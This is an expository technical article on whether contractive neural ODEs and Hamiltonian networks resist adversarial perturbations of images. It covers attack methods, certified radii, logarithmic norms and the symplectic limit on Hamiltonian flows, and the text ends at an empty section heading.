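# Contractive neural ODEs and Hamiltonian networks as robust classifiers

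## Neural ODEs, input perturbations and how robustness is measured

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network in which data evolve continuously under a differential equation learned from examples, instead of passing through a stack of separate layers. Mathematicians have long studied when such equations are stable, meaning that a small change to a solution's starting point makes only a small difference later. In a neural ODE, the starting point comes from the input, such as an image, so a network with sufficiently stable dynamics might resist the small changes to images that fool ordinary classifiers. The most important kind of stability for this subject is contraction, under which the distance between any two solutions shrinks at least exponentially.

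### Scores and small perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image as a single vector x, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) define the margin as the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. A perturbation of the input can change the prediction only if it closes that gap.

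Very small perturbations are enough to make ordinary networks misclassify an input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the term adversarial example for an input altered slightly, in the worst possible direction, so that the model gets it wrong. They altered a photograph of a panda by 0.007 per pixel on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. This is equivalent to one step on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) recounts.

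How small is small? That depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δₙ. Two norms matter here:

- Euclidean norm (l2): ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
- Maximum norm (l-infinity): ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

An l-infinity limit of ε means that no pixel's value may change by more than ε, but every pixel may change by that much at once. The l2 and l-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a perturbation of size 0.3 in l-infinity and 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in l2. A proof that covers all l2 perturbations up to 0.3 covers all l-infinity perturbations only up to about 0.011, which is less than three grey levels. Stability theory for neural ODEs often uses l2 and attacks often use l-infinity, so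 a guarantee that looks large in l2 may cover only small l-infinity attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the fragility with a linear model, where the score is w·x with weight vector w. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the score increases most when each pixel moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The increase is then εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. With enough pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

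### From residual layers to a differential equation

A residual network, or ResNet, is a network whose layers each add a correction to their input. In the form that Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, use, one layer computes

x_new = x + h f(x),

where f is a small block of trainable operations, such as a weight matrix followed by a nonlinear function, and h is a positive number. The original ResNet has h = 1.

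Suppose instead that x changes over time according to dx/dt = f(x). A Taylor expansion over a short time h gives

x(t + h) = x(t) + h f(x(t)) + terms of order h².

Dropping the last terms gives exactly the residual layer. This approximation is the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, so a stack of N residual layers is N Euler steps over a total time T = Nh. Weights that differ between layers correspond to an f that varies with time.

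For example, if dx/dt = −x and h = 0.1, each layer multiplies x by 0.9, so two inputs that start a distance of 1 apart are 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 apart after ten layers. The exact solution also contracts, but slightly more slowly, leaving them e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 apart at time 1.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps, and made the differential equation itself the model. A complete classifier has three parts, which Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, write out in essentially this form:

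1. The input layer turns the image into an initial state, z(0) = φ(x).
2. The state evolves by dz/dt = f(z, t) from time 0 to time T.
3. The output layer turns the final state into class scores, y = ψ(z(T)).

The map from z(0) to z(T) is called the flow. It cannot change the number of dimensions, which is one reason the classifier also includes φ and ψ. In an image classifier, φ usually consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. φ shrinks or stretches a perturbation of the image before it reaches the differential equation, and ψ then acts on the output of the flow, so a well-behaved flow does not by itself determine how the whole classifier behaves.

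An ODE with a learned f rarely has a closed-form solution, so a numerical solver computes z(T) by evaluating f at a sequence of points. A fixed-step solver takes the same steps for every input, so the network it runs is a residual network with small steps, or a similar network. An adaptive solver estimates its error and adjusts the step length to keep that error within a tolerance. Chen and colleagues found that a looser tolerance reduces computation but makes the result less exact, and that the number of evaluations grows during training. The number of evaluations also depends on the input, which complicates attacks that use gradients.

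Neural ODEs can be about as accurate as ResNets on easy data. On MNIST, the neural ODE of Chen and colleagues had a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a ResNet with 0.60 million.

### How attacks search for a perturbation

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) state the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation δ, within the limit, that maximises the loss J(x + δ, y). Training minimises this loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a poor score. Finding the true maximum is generally intractable, so practical attacks approximate it.

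The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction that raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. This is exactly the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes, but it can be far from the worst case when the loss surface is curved, because the direction that raises the loss at x may not raise it a distance ε away.

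Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack projects the image back into it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. This is evidence that PGD is a strong attack of its type, though they acknowledge that it might miss isolated points where the loss is higher.

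Both attacks rely on the gradient being informative. A network can have tiny, noisy or misleading gradients and still have adversarial examples all around its inputs. The defence then appears to succeed because the attack fails to find them, a problem called gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks can check for this. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used one called SPSA, which needs only the network's scores. It nudges all the pixels at once in a random pattern of plus and minus signs, then in the opposite pattern, and compares the margins between the scores. It averages the results over many such patterns to estimate a direction, then takes a step that way.

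PixelDefend, a defence for small colour images, had 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation but under 10% against stronger attacks. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero.

On a network without gradient masking, a gradient-free attack should do worse than PGD because it uses less information. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), for example, the strongest model kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, and 61.1% under PGD. The reverse order would be a warning sign of gradient masking. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and advise against ever using FGSM as the only test.

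Random noise is a much weaker test than any of these. In the linear model, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect on the score is εm√n, compared with εmn in the worst case. For an MNIST image, that is 28 times smaller. Sampling more noise does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. Noise tests are useful for measuring robustness to blurry cameras and bad transmission, but a network can pass them and still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

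### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Robustness can refer to two measures. The first, accuracy under attack, is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

A certified radius is a distance within which provably no change to the input can alter the prediction. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a prediction may be stable well beyond the distance that anyone can prove. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability, since a network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, and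 a linear classifier is trivial to certify but its certified radii may be too small to be useful.

If a network has 60% accuracy under attack and 40% certified accuracy, for the same norm and the same ε, its true robust accuracy on that test set is between the two. Comparing one network's 60% accuracy under attack with another's 40% certified accuracy doesn't show which is more robust. A certificate also doesn't make a prediction correct, since a confident mistake can have a large certified radius.

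### The stability hypothesis

The hypothesis that stable dynamics make a classifier resistant to changes in its input is slightly older than the neural ODE. Haber and Ruthotto argued in 2017 that a network with unstable propagation amplifies small perturbations, including adversarial ones, and that designers should borrow stability conditions from differential equations. They illustrated this with ten identical layers acting on points in the plane. One weight matrix sent two neighbouring points in opposite directions, another pulled every point towards the origin, and a third, antisymmetric matrix rotated the points and preserved the distances between them. They preferred the rotation because the pull towards the origin erases differences that the classifier needs. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) also connects instability with adversarial attacks,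 and calls stability necessary but not sufficient for a network to generalise well.

The 2018 neural ODE paper was mainly about memory, computation and generative models. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) were the first to systematically compare the robustness of neural ODEs and convolutional networks, in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (ICLR 2020). They gave both networks the same input and output layers and nearly the same number of parameters. The middle block was a residual block in one network and a neural ODE, solved with ten Euler steps, in the other. They trained each model three times, on clean images alone or with noisy copies added. They tested the models on MNIST, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and ImgNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

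| Images | Training images | Attack and l-infinity limit | Convolutional network | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean | FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| ImgNet10 | clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| MNIST | clean and noisy | FGSM, 0.3 | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| MNIST | clean and noisy | PGD, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SVHN | clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
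| ImgNet10 | clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The neural ODE does best in every row, but on ImgNet10 its advantage under PGD is about the size of the variation between training runs. The percentages cover only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so they are higher than accuracy under attack over the full test set. The choice of attack also matters a lot. On MNIST, at the same limit of 0.3, the neural ODE drops from 71.5% under FGSM to 13.0% under PGD, although it classified 99.4% of heavily noisy digits correctly. Yan and colleagues report no gradient-free attack and do not give the number of PGD steps, so gradient masking remains possible.

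The two networks also differed in depth, since the neural ODE ran its middle block ten times and the convolutional network ran its own once. In a further MNIST experiment, Yan and colleagues compared 20 Euler steps with 20 residual blocks that shared their weights. Under FGSM at 0.3, the neural ODE led by 53.4% to 49.7%, down from a gap of 18 points in the original comparison. Under PGD at 0.2, it led by 11.8% to 4.8%. It kept some advantage, but much of the original gap seems to come from repeating a block many times in small steps, which a discrete network can also do.

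They attribute the advantage to the fact that solutions of a differential equation with a well-behaved f never cross. In one dimension, a solution that starts between two others stays between them, so its neighbours limit how far a perturbed solution can stray. But this doesn't guarantee robustness, because the neighbours can move apart. Solutions of dz/dt = 5z never cross, yet the distance between any two of them grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one unit of time. In two or more dimensions, neighbouring solutions don't confine a solution at all, because one curve can go around another.

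To resist perturbations, a neural ODE must limit the distance between states. Gronwall's inequality gives a general bound, which allows distances to grow by a factor of up to exp(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two states. Yan and colleagues considered L too hard to control directly, so they added a training penalty that encourages the state to settle down. Zakwan and colleagues instead built the network so that distances must shrink like exp(−ct) for some positive rate c. This is the contractive form of the hypothesis. Their MNIST experiments tested the network only against random noise.

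## How contraction bounds the effect of an input change

A neural ODE dz/dt = f(z, t) is contractive if any two of its solutions, z and z̃, satisfy

‖z̃(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ exp(−ct) ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖

for some positive contraction rate c and every time t from 0 to T. One solution can start from a clean image and the other from a perturbed copy, after the input layer has encoded both. With c = 2 and T = 1, the final states are at most 0.135 times as far apart as the initial ones.

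Zakwan and colleagues' 2022 paper on Hamiltonian networks uses a looser definition, with a constant C in front of the exponential. If C = 20, distances may first grow as much as twentyfold. Over a fixed time T, this definition excludes almost no neural ODEs. Gronwall's inequality limits growth to a factor of exp(KT), where K is the Lipschitz constant of f, so any neural ODE with a finite K meets the definition once C is as large as exp((K + c)T). *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) sets C = 1, so distances must shrink from the start. Only the definition with C = 1 gives a useful bound at time T without further work.

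### Deriving the bound

The definition concerns solutions, which rarely have a formula. A practical test has to work on f directly, and Ehrhardt and colleagues derive one in a few lines. Write e = z̃ − z for the difference between two solutions. Then

d/dt ‖e‖² = 2 e · (f(z̃, t) − f(z, t)).

The solutions approach each other when the difference between their velocities points against the difference between their positions. Suppose that for every pair of states

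(z̃ − z) · (f(z̃, t) − f(z, t)) ≤ −c ‖z̃ − z‖².

This is a one-sided Lipschitz condition. It gives d/dt ‖e‖² ≤ −2c ‖e‖², so exp(2ct) ‖e‖² never increases. Therefore ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2ct) ‖e(0)‖², and taking square roots gives the contraction bound.

For a differentiable f, the condition is easier to check using the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, than by comparing every pair of states. Along the straight line from z to z̃, f changes by the average of J on that line, multiplied by e, so the left side of the condition is an average of terms eᵀJe. Only the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, contributes to each term, because the antisymmetric part moves e at right angles to itself, which doesn't change its length. If every eigenvalue of the symmetric part is at most −c at every state and time, then eᵀJe ≤ −c‖e‖², and the flow multiplies every distance by at most exp(−cT).

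Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021) prove in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* that, for any norm, a continuously differentiable f contracts at rate c if and only if its Jacobian passes the corresponding test.

The 2025 paper by Zakwan and colleagues requires every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ to be below −ρ and gives the contraction rate as ρ, but by the derivation above, this condition guarantees a rate of only ρ/2. For example, if dz/dt = −z/2, then J + Jᵀ = −1 and the condition holds for every ρ below 1, but distances shrink as exp(−t/2), a rate of only 1/2. A certified radius computed with ρ instead of ρ/2 would be too large by a factor of exp(ρT/2).

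### The logarithmic norm

The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is the Euclidean case of a more general quantity, the logarithmic norm, which Dahlquist and Lozinskii discovered in 1958, as *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) recounts. For a matrix A and a chosen norm,

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖I + hA‖ is the largest factor by which I + hA can stretch a vector. Under the linear system de/dt = Ae, a short Euler step multiplies a perturbation by I + hA. So μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any perturbation can grow at that instant.

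The logarithmic norm isn't actually a norm, because it can be negative. This makes it useful here, since a negative value shows that distances between solutions shrink. For example, dz/dt = −z has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so Gronwall's inequality only shows that distances grow by a factor of at most e over one unit of time. The logarithmic norm is −1, which gives the correct factor, 1/e. The bounds differ because the Lipschitz constant measures only how strongly f reacts to a change in the state, while the logarithmic norm also accounts for the direction of the reaction.

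The rate can also vary over time. If the largest logarithmic norm at time t is m(t), distances change by a factor of at most exp(∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt). For example, a flow that expands at rate 1 for half a unit of time and then contracts at rate 3 for another half unit brings the final states closer by a factor of e. A classifier uses only the final state, so the flow doesn't need to contract at every moment, but a constant rate is easier to build into a network.

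The mathematics of contraction is much older than neural ODEs. Davydov and colleagues trace contraction through logarithmic norms back to Lewis, Demidovich and Krasovskii. They credit Lohmiller and Slotine with introducing contraction theory in a 1998 paper. Control engineers have developed most of the theory since then, and the tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) covers its use with learned models.

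### Why ordinary stability is not enough

Textbooks on differential equations usually define stability around an equilibrium, a state at which f is zero. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if solutions that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if nearby solutions also converge to it. Both properties allow a perturbation to grow a great deal at first.

Consider dz/dt = Az with

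A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]].

Both eigenvalues are −1, so every solution converges to the origin, but perturbations can grow first. A solution that starts at (a, b) reaches exp(−t) × (a + 10tb, b) at time t, so a perturbation of (0, 1) becomes (3.68, 0.37) at t = 1, which is 3.7 times its original length. The worst-case growth peaks at about t = 0.98, and some perturbations don't return to their original size until about t = 3.6. According to Ehrhardt and colleagues, neural ODEs typically run until T = 1, which is close to the peak in this example.

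The symmetric part of A is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so the logarithmic norm is +4 and the system isn't contractive in the Euclidean norm. At t = 1, this bounds the growth of a perturbation by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, but the actual factor is 3.7. The bound is loose because a perturbation in the fastest-growing direction soon turns away from that direction. A negative logarithmic norm proves that perturbations shrink, but a positive one doesn't determine whether they eventually do.

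The 2025 paper by Zakwan and colleagues makes the same objection to designs that rely on asymptotic stability, which allows distances to become arbitrarily large at a finite time even if they eventually vanish. For example, replacing the 10 in A with 1,000 raises the growth at t = 1 to about 368, while the eigenvalues stay at −1.

This system becomes contractive if distance is measured differently. If the second coordinate counts ten times as much, so that the length of (x, y) is √(x² + 100y²), the system contracts at rate 0.5. Converting back to Euclidean distance can multiply the bound by 10, so the bound at t = 1 is 10 × exp(−0.5), or about 6.1. This conversion factor is one source of the constant C in the looser definition. A proof of contraction in a weighted norm is valid, but an attack's size is usually limited in an ordinary norm, so the classifier's guarantee must include the conversion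 factor.

Davydov and colleagues also define equilibrium contraction, a weaker property under which every solution converges exponentially to an equilibrium. That isn't enough for a classifier either, because a clean image and its perturbed copy give two solutions that may both be far from the equilibrium, and robustness depends on the distance between them. In one dimension, take dz/dt = −z(1.5 + sin 10z). Every solution approaches 0 at a rate between 0.5 and 2.5, but near z = 0.94 the derivative of the right-hand side is about +7.9, so neighbouring solutions there initially separate quickly.

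Contraction implies asymptotic stability when f doesn't depend on time. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that such a system has exactly one equilibrium, to which every solution converges. This limits what a contractive network can represent, though a finite T stops the states from collapsing to a single point.

### From the flow to the whole classifier

Lipschitz constants multiply when one map follows another. If Lip(φ) and Lip(ψ) are the Lipschitz constants of the input and output layers, the Lipschitz constant L of the whole classifier satisfies

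L ≤ Lip(φ) × exp(−cT) × Lip(ψ).

A perturbation δ of the image changes the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖ in the Euclidean norm. How much can this change the gap between two classes? The gap is one score minus another, and a change of length s in the score vector alters the difference between two of its entries by at most √2 s. The worst case lowers the winning score by s/√2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount. The prediction therefore survives every perturbation smaller than

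certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

Brau and colleagues give this as the basic certificate for networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and computing it takes one run of the network. Ehrhardt and colleagues use margin/(2L), which is also valid but about 29% smaller because they assume both scores could move by the full s, which no single change of length s can cause.

For example, suppose the input layer can stretch distances by at most 3 and the output layer by at most 5, and that the ODE has c = 2 and T = 1. Then

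L ≤ 3 × 0.135 × 5 ≈ 2.03.

An image with a margin of 1.5 has a certified radius of 1.5/(1.414 × 2.03), or about 0.52. If the flow were merely non-expansive, L could be 15, and the radius would be about 0.07. With the asymptotically stable matrix A as the dynamics, the flow would multiply that L of 15 by 3.7, and the radius would be 0.019.

The product can greatly overestimate the true L, for example when the input layer stretches most in a direction that the flow shrinks strongly. The certificate is still valid, because an overestimate only makes the radius smaller than it could be.

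The guarantee fails if L is underestimated. Implementations often estimate the largest stretch of a weight matrix by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the result settles. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. They also report that Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier for networks of this kind, found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, 98.42% of MNIST test images were certified at an l2 radius of 1.58, but adversarial examples within that distance were more common than the certificates allowed.

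### Does contractive mean robust?

Both papers by Zakwan and colleagues infer robustness directly from contraction. The 2022 paper notes that the sensitivity of the final state to the initial state is below 1 and concludes that the network is robust. The 2025 paper reasons in the same way, leaving out the input and output layers for brevity. This reasoning is correct for the state of the ODE, but it has a gap for the predicted class because it doesn't account for those layers.

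Dividing all the scores in the worked example by 10 reduces L from 2.03 to 0.203 and the margin from 1.5 to 0.15. The certified radius is still 0.52, and the prediction for every image, clean or attacked, stays the same. So a Lipschitz constant below 1 is not evidence of robustness on its own, because dividing a classifier's scores by a large enough number brings any finite Lipschitz constant below 1.

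Contraction does not guarantee robustness unless something limits the output layer, because that layer can undo the contraction. Suppose the dynamics are dz/dt = −cz, which is contractive for any positive c. Over time T, the flow multiplies every state by exp(−cT). If the output layer is linear with weight matrix W, replacing W with exp(cT)W cancels the contraction. The scores are then Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the state entering the flow, exactly as if there were no ODE. With cT = 10, the flow shrinks every perturbation by a factor of about 22,000, but the classifier has the same adversarial examples as it would without the flow.

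Training can enlarge the output weights, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the class scores of correctly classified images move further apart. If the flow compresses the states, larger output weights are the easiest way to restore that separation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this but doesn't prevent it. The contraction penalties in the 2025 paper apply to the ODE's weights, not the output layer's.

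What about limiting both outer layers and then making the contraction very strong? This doesn't work either. Take two images with different predicted classes, margins M₁ and M₂, and distance D between them. The gap between the two classes must change sign on the way from one image to the other, and it can change by at most √2 LD, so

M₁ + M₂ ≤ √2 LD.

Halving L halves the room for margins too. The two certified radii can never add up to more than D, whatever the contraction rate.

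So the goal is to increase the margin relative to L. The margin alone can be misleading, as Brau and colleagues show with one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard ResNet had a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

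Contraction is still useful because it puts a known limit on the part of the network that would otherwise be hardest to control. A non-expansive flow also does this, with a factor of 1 instead of exp(−cT). A contractive flow might do better if it shrinks the directions that don't matter for the class much more than the directions that do. The factor exp(−cT) reflects only the slowest-shrinking direction, so a certificate based on it does not capture this advantage.

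### How training produces the margin

Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that M is negative when the network is wrong. A correct prediction has a certified radius above ε exactly when M > √2 Lε. The most direct way to train for this is the hinge loss

max(0, √2 Lε − M),

which penalises each image by the amount of margin it still lacks and ignores it once it has enough.

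Brau and colleagues describe a smoother alternative, which began with Tsuzuku and colleagues and to which Prach and Lampert added a temperature. It subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and then applies the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A typical offset is m = √2 Lε. With two classes, and with the final multiplication by t that they include, the loss is

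t log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

The offset makes the task harder during training than at test time. An image with M = m is already certified at ε, but it has the same loss as an image on the decision boundary would have without the offset.

The temperature decides which images training concentrates on. The derivative of the loss shows that an image pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + exp((M − m)/t)). Take L = 1 and ε = 0.141, so that m = 0.2, and compare two images:

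| Image | Margin M | Pull at t = 0.05 | Pull at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | −0.1 | 0.998 | 0.574 |
| Correct and already certified | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.426 |

At the low temperature, the loss is close to the hinge loss, and the misclassified image influences training about 400 times as strongly as the certified one. At the high temperature, its influence is only 1.35 times as strong. Training at this temperature keeps widening margins that are already adequate, partly instead of correcting images that it could have corrected. This is consistent with Brau and colleagues' report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on clean images more.

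All of this depends on L being fixed. Multiplying the scores and the offset by 10 has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the temperature by 10. If the output layer's weights are unconstrained, training can change the effective temperature and satisfy a fixed offset just by enlarging the scores. Limiting the Lipschitz constants of the outer layers prevents this.

GloRo puts L into the loss instead. It adds a class for abstention, whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 Lε. The network outputs a real class only if that class is certified at ε, and ordinary cross-entropy training on the enlarged set of classes encourages both a smaller L and a larger margin. For a contractive neural ODE, either approach would use a bound on the flow to train the classifier.

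### Which norm to contract in

The results so far certify robustness to l2 perturbations, but they cover only small l-infinity attacks. For an image with d pixel values, a perturbation's l2 norm can be up to √d times its l-infinity norm. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A common attack limit of 8/255 per value therefore allows an l2 perturbation of up to 1.74, while certified l2 accuracy is usually reported at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. A certificate at that radius covers l-infinity changes of only up to 0.65 of one grey level.

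Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* that a network with a small l2 Lipschitz constant can itself be very sensitive to small changes spread across the whole input. For example, a linear score whose d weights all equal 1/√d has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1, but an l-infinity change of ε can move it by about 55ε on a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072.

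One answer is to prove contraction in the l-infinity norm from the start. The derivation works as before with a different logarithmic norm:

μ∞(A) = the largest value, over all rows i, of aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ|, where the sum runs over j ≠ i.

The l-infinity matrix measure of the Jacobian is negative when every diagonal entry is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If the Lipschitz constant L is measured in l-infinity for both images and scores, the certified radius becomes margin/(2L), because a change of a given l-infinity size in the scores can lower one score and raise another by that full amount.

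Contraction in one norm doesn't imply contraction in the other. All three of these linear systems are asymptotically stable:

| Matrix A | Logarithmic norm, l2 | Logarithmic norm, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] | +4 | +9 |
| [[−0.1, 1], [−1, −0.1]] | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| [[−1, 0.9], [0, −0.1]] | +0.09 | −0.1 |

The second matrix is a rotation with slight damping. Rotation preserves a vector's Euclidean length but can increase its largest entry, for example by turning (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). For this reason, Hamiltonian networks, which build their dynamics around a skew-symmetric matrix, are naturally suited to l2 rather than l-infinity.

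Jafarpour and colleagues apply l-infinity contraction to implicit networks, which find a state z that solves z = F(z, x) for the input x. Such a network can reach its answer by following dz/dt = −z + F(z, x) until the state stops moving, and the averaged iteration that they use is the forward Euler method for this equation. Let a be the largest l-infinity logarithmic norm of the Jacobian of F with respect to z, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of F with respect to x. If a < 1, the equation contracts at rate 1 − a, each input has exactly one solution, and the solutions for two inputs x and x′ are at most

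K/(1 − a) × ‖x − x′‖∞

apart. With K = 2 and a = −1, for instance, the map from input to state is non-expansive in l-infinity.

An implicit network keeps the image in its equation throughout, so contraction erases only an arbitrary starting state. In a neural ODE, the image only sets the starting state, which a contractive flow gradually erases, so running the flow for too long erases the class along with the perturbation. Jafarpour and colleagues report that their networks were more accurate than earlier implicit models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding the Lipschitz bound to the training loss also improved robustness to some kinds of adversarial perturbation.

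L-infinity contraction becomes more restrictive as a neural ODE classifier gets wider. In a dense Jacobian with 1,000 rows, each diagonal entry must be negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the absolute values of the other 999 entries in its row. If those absolute values average 0.01, the diagonal entry must be below about −10, which makes every unit decay quickly towards a value set by the other units. Weighting the norm relaxes the condition, as the earlier change of norm did for l2, but the certificate must then include a conversion factor that depends on the weights.

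## Hamiltonian networks, with and without damping

Hamiltonian mechanics describes motion in which the total energy stays constant, such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum. A Hamiltonian network uses the same kind of equation for its hidden state z:

dz/dt = J ∇H(z).

H is an energy function that the network learns, ∇H is its gradient, and J is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Jᵀ = −J. (From here on, J no longer stands for a Jacobian.) Multiplying a vector by such a matrix gives a vector at right angles to it. The gradient points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the state moves along a surface of constant energy:

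dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ J ∇H = 0.

In the textbook case, the state consists of a position q and a momentum p, which follow dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. With H = (q² + p²)/2, the state circles the origin forever. Haber and Ruthotto preferred this rotation to a pull towards the origin, and a learned H generalises it to other curved paths.

### A design for trainable depth

Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, choose an energy that makes the equation look like an ordinary network layer. They apply a scalar function to each entry of Kz + b, where K is a weight matrix and b a bias vector, and add up the results. If the scalar function is log cosh, its derivative is the common activation function tanh, and the dynamics become

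dz/dt = J Kᵀ tanh(Kz + b).

A standard residual layer contains only tanh(Kz + b). With J fixed, the Hamiltonian version has no extra parameters, because it uses K twice. K and b may vary over time, as weights vary between layers, but the energy is then no longer exactly conserved.

Galimberti and colleagues obtain a finite network by using either forward Euler steps or semi-implicit Euler steps, which update p and then use the new p to update q. They prefer semi-implicit steps because forward Euler can make the state grow exponentially with depth even when the differential equation is stable.

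Hamiltonian networks were designed to make very deep networks trainable rather than robust. Training computes how the loss depends on an early layer's weights by multiplying the Jacobians of all the later layers. If this product is close to zero, the early layers hardly learn, a problem called vanishing gradients. In an example from Ehrhardt and colleagues, an ordinary 12-layer network trained to separate two sets of points in the plane reached a test accuracy of only 51%. Their survey presents Hamiltonian networks as a remedy for this problem and recommends non-expansive networks for robustness.

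The two aims conflict because both depend on the size of the same matrix, the Jacobian M of z(T) with respect to z(0), also called the sensitivity matrix. A small perturbation δ of the initial state changes z(T) by approximately Mδ, so robustness suffers if M is too large, but training goes badly if M is too small.

### Why a Hamiltonian flow cannot contract

Galimberti and colleagues prove that if J is constant, M satisfies the symplectic identity

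M J Mᵀ = J.

The proof is short. Let G be the matrix of second derivatives of H, which is symmetric. M starts as the identity matrix and obeys dM/dt = JGM. Write W = M J Mᵀ. Then W starts at J and obeys

dW/dt = JGW − WGJ.

If W = J, both terms on the right equal JGJ and cancel, so W stays at J. Taking Euclidean norms of the identity gives ‖J‖ ≤ ‖M‖² ‖J‖, so ‖M‖ ≥ 1 for any nonzero J.

This holds for every input, depth and choice of K and b. Perturbations in at least one direction do not shrink, which is good for training but also means that no Hamiltonian flow is contractive.

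The Jacobian JG has zero trace because J is skew-symmetric and G is symmetric, so the flow preserves volume. If it squeezes a small ball of states in one direction, it must stretch the ball in another.

A Hamiltonian flow can be non-expansive only in a trivial way. Because it preserves volume, it can't shrink one direction without stretching another. A non-expansive Hamiltonian flow therefore preserves all distances, so it only rotates, reflects or shifts the whole space, and a linear output layer could achieve the same effect with different weights. The reason to use a nonlinear network is to bend the space, and any Hamiltonian flow that does this stretches some perturbations at some inputs.

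### Bounded orbits can still amplify perturbations

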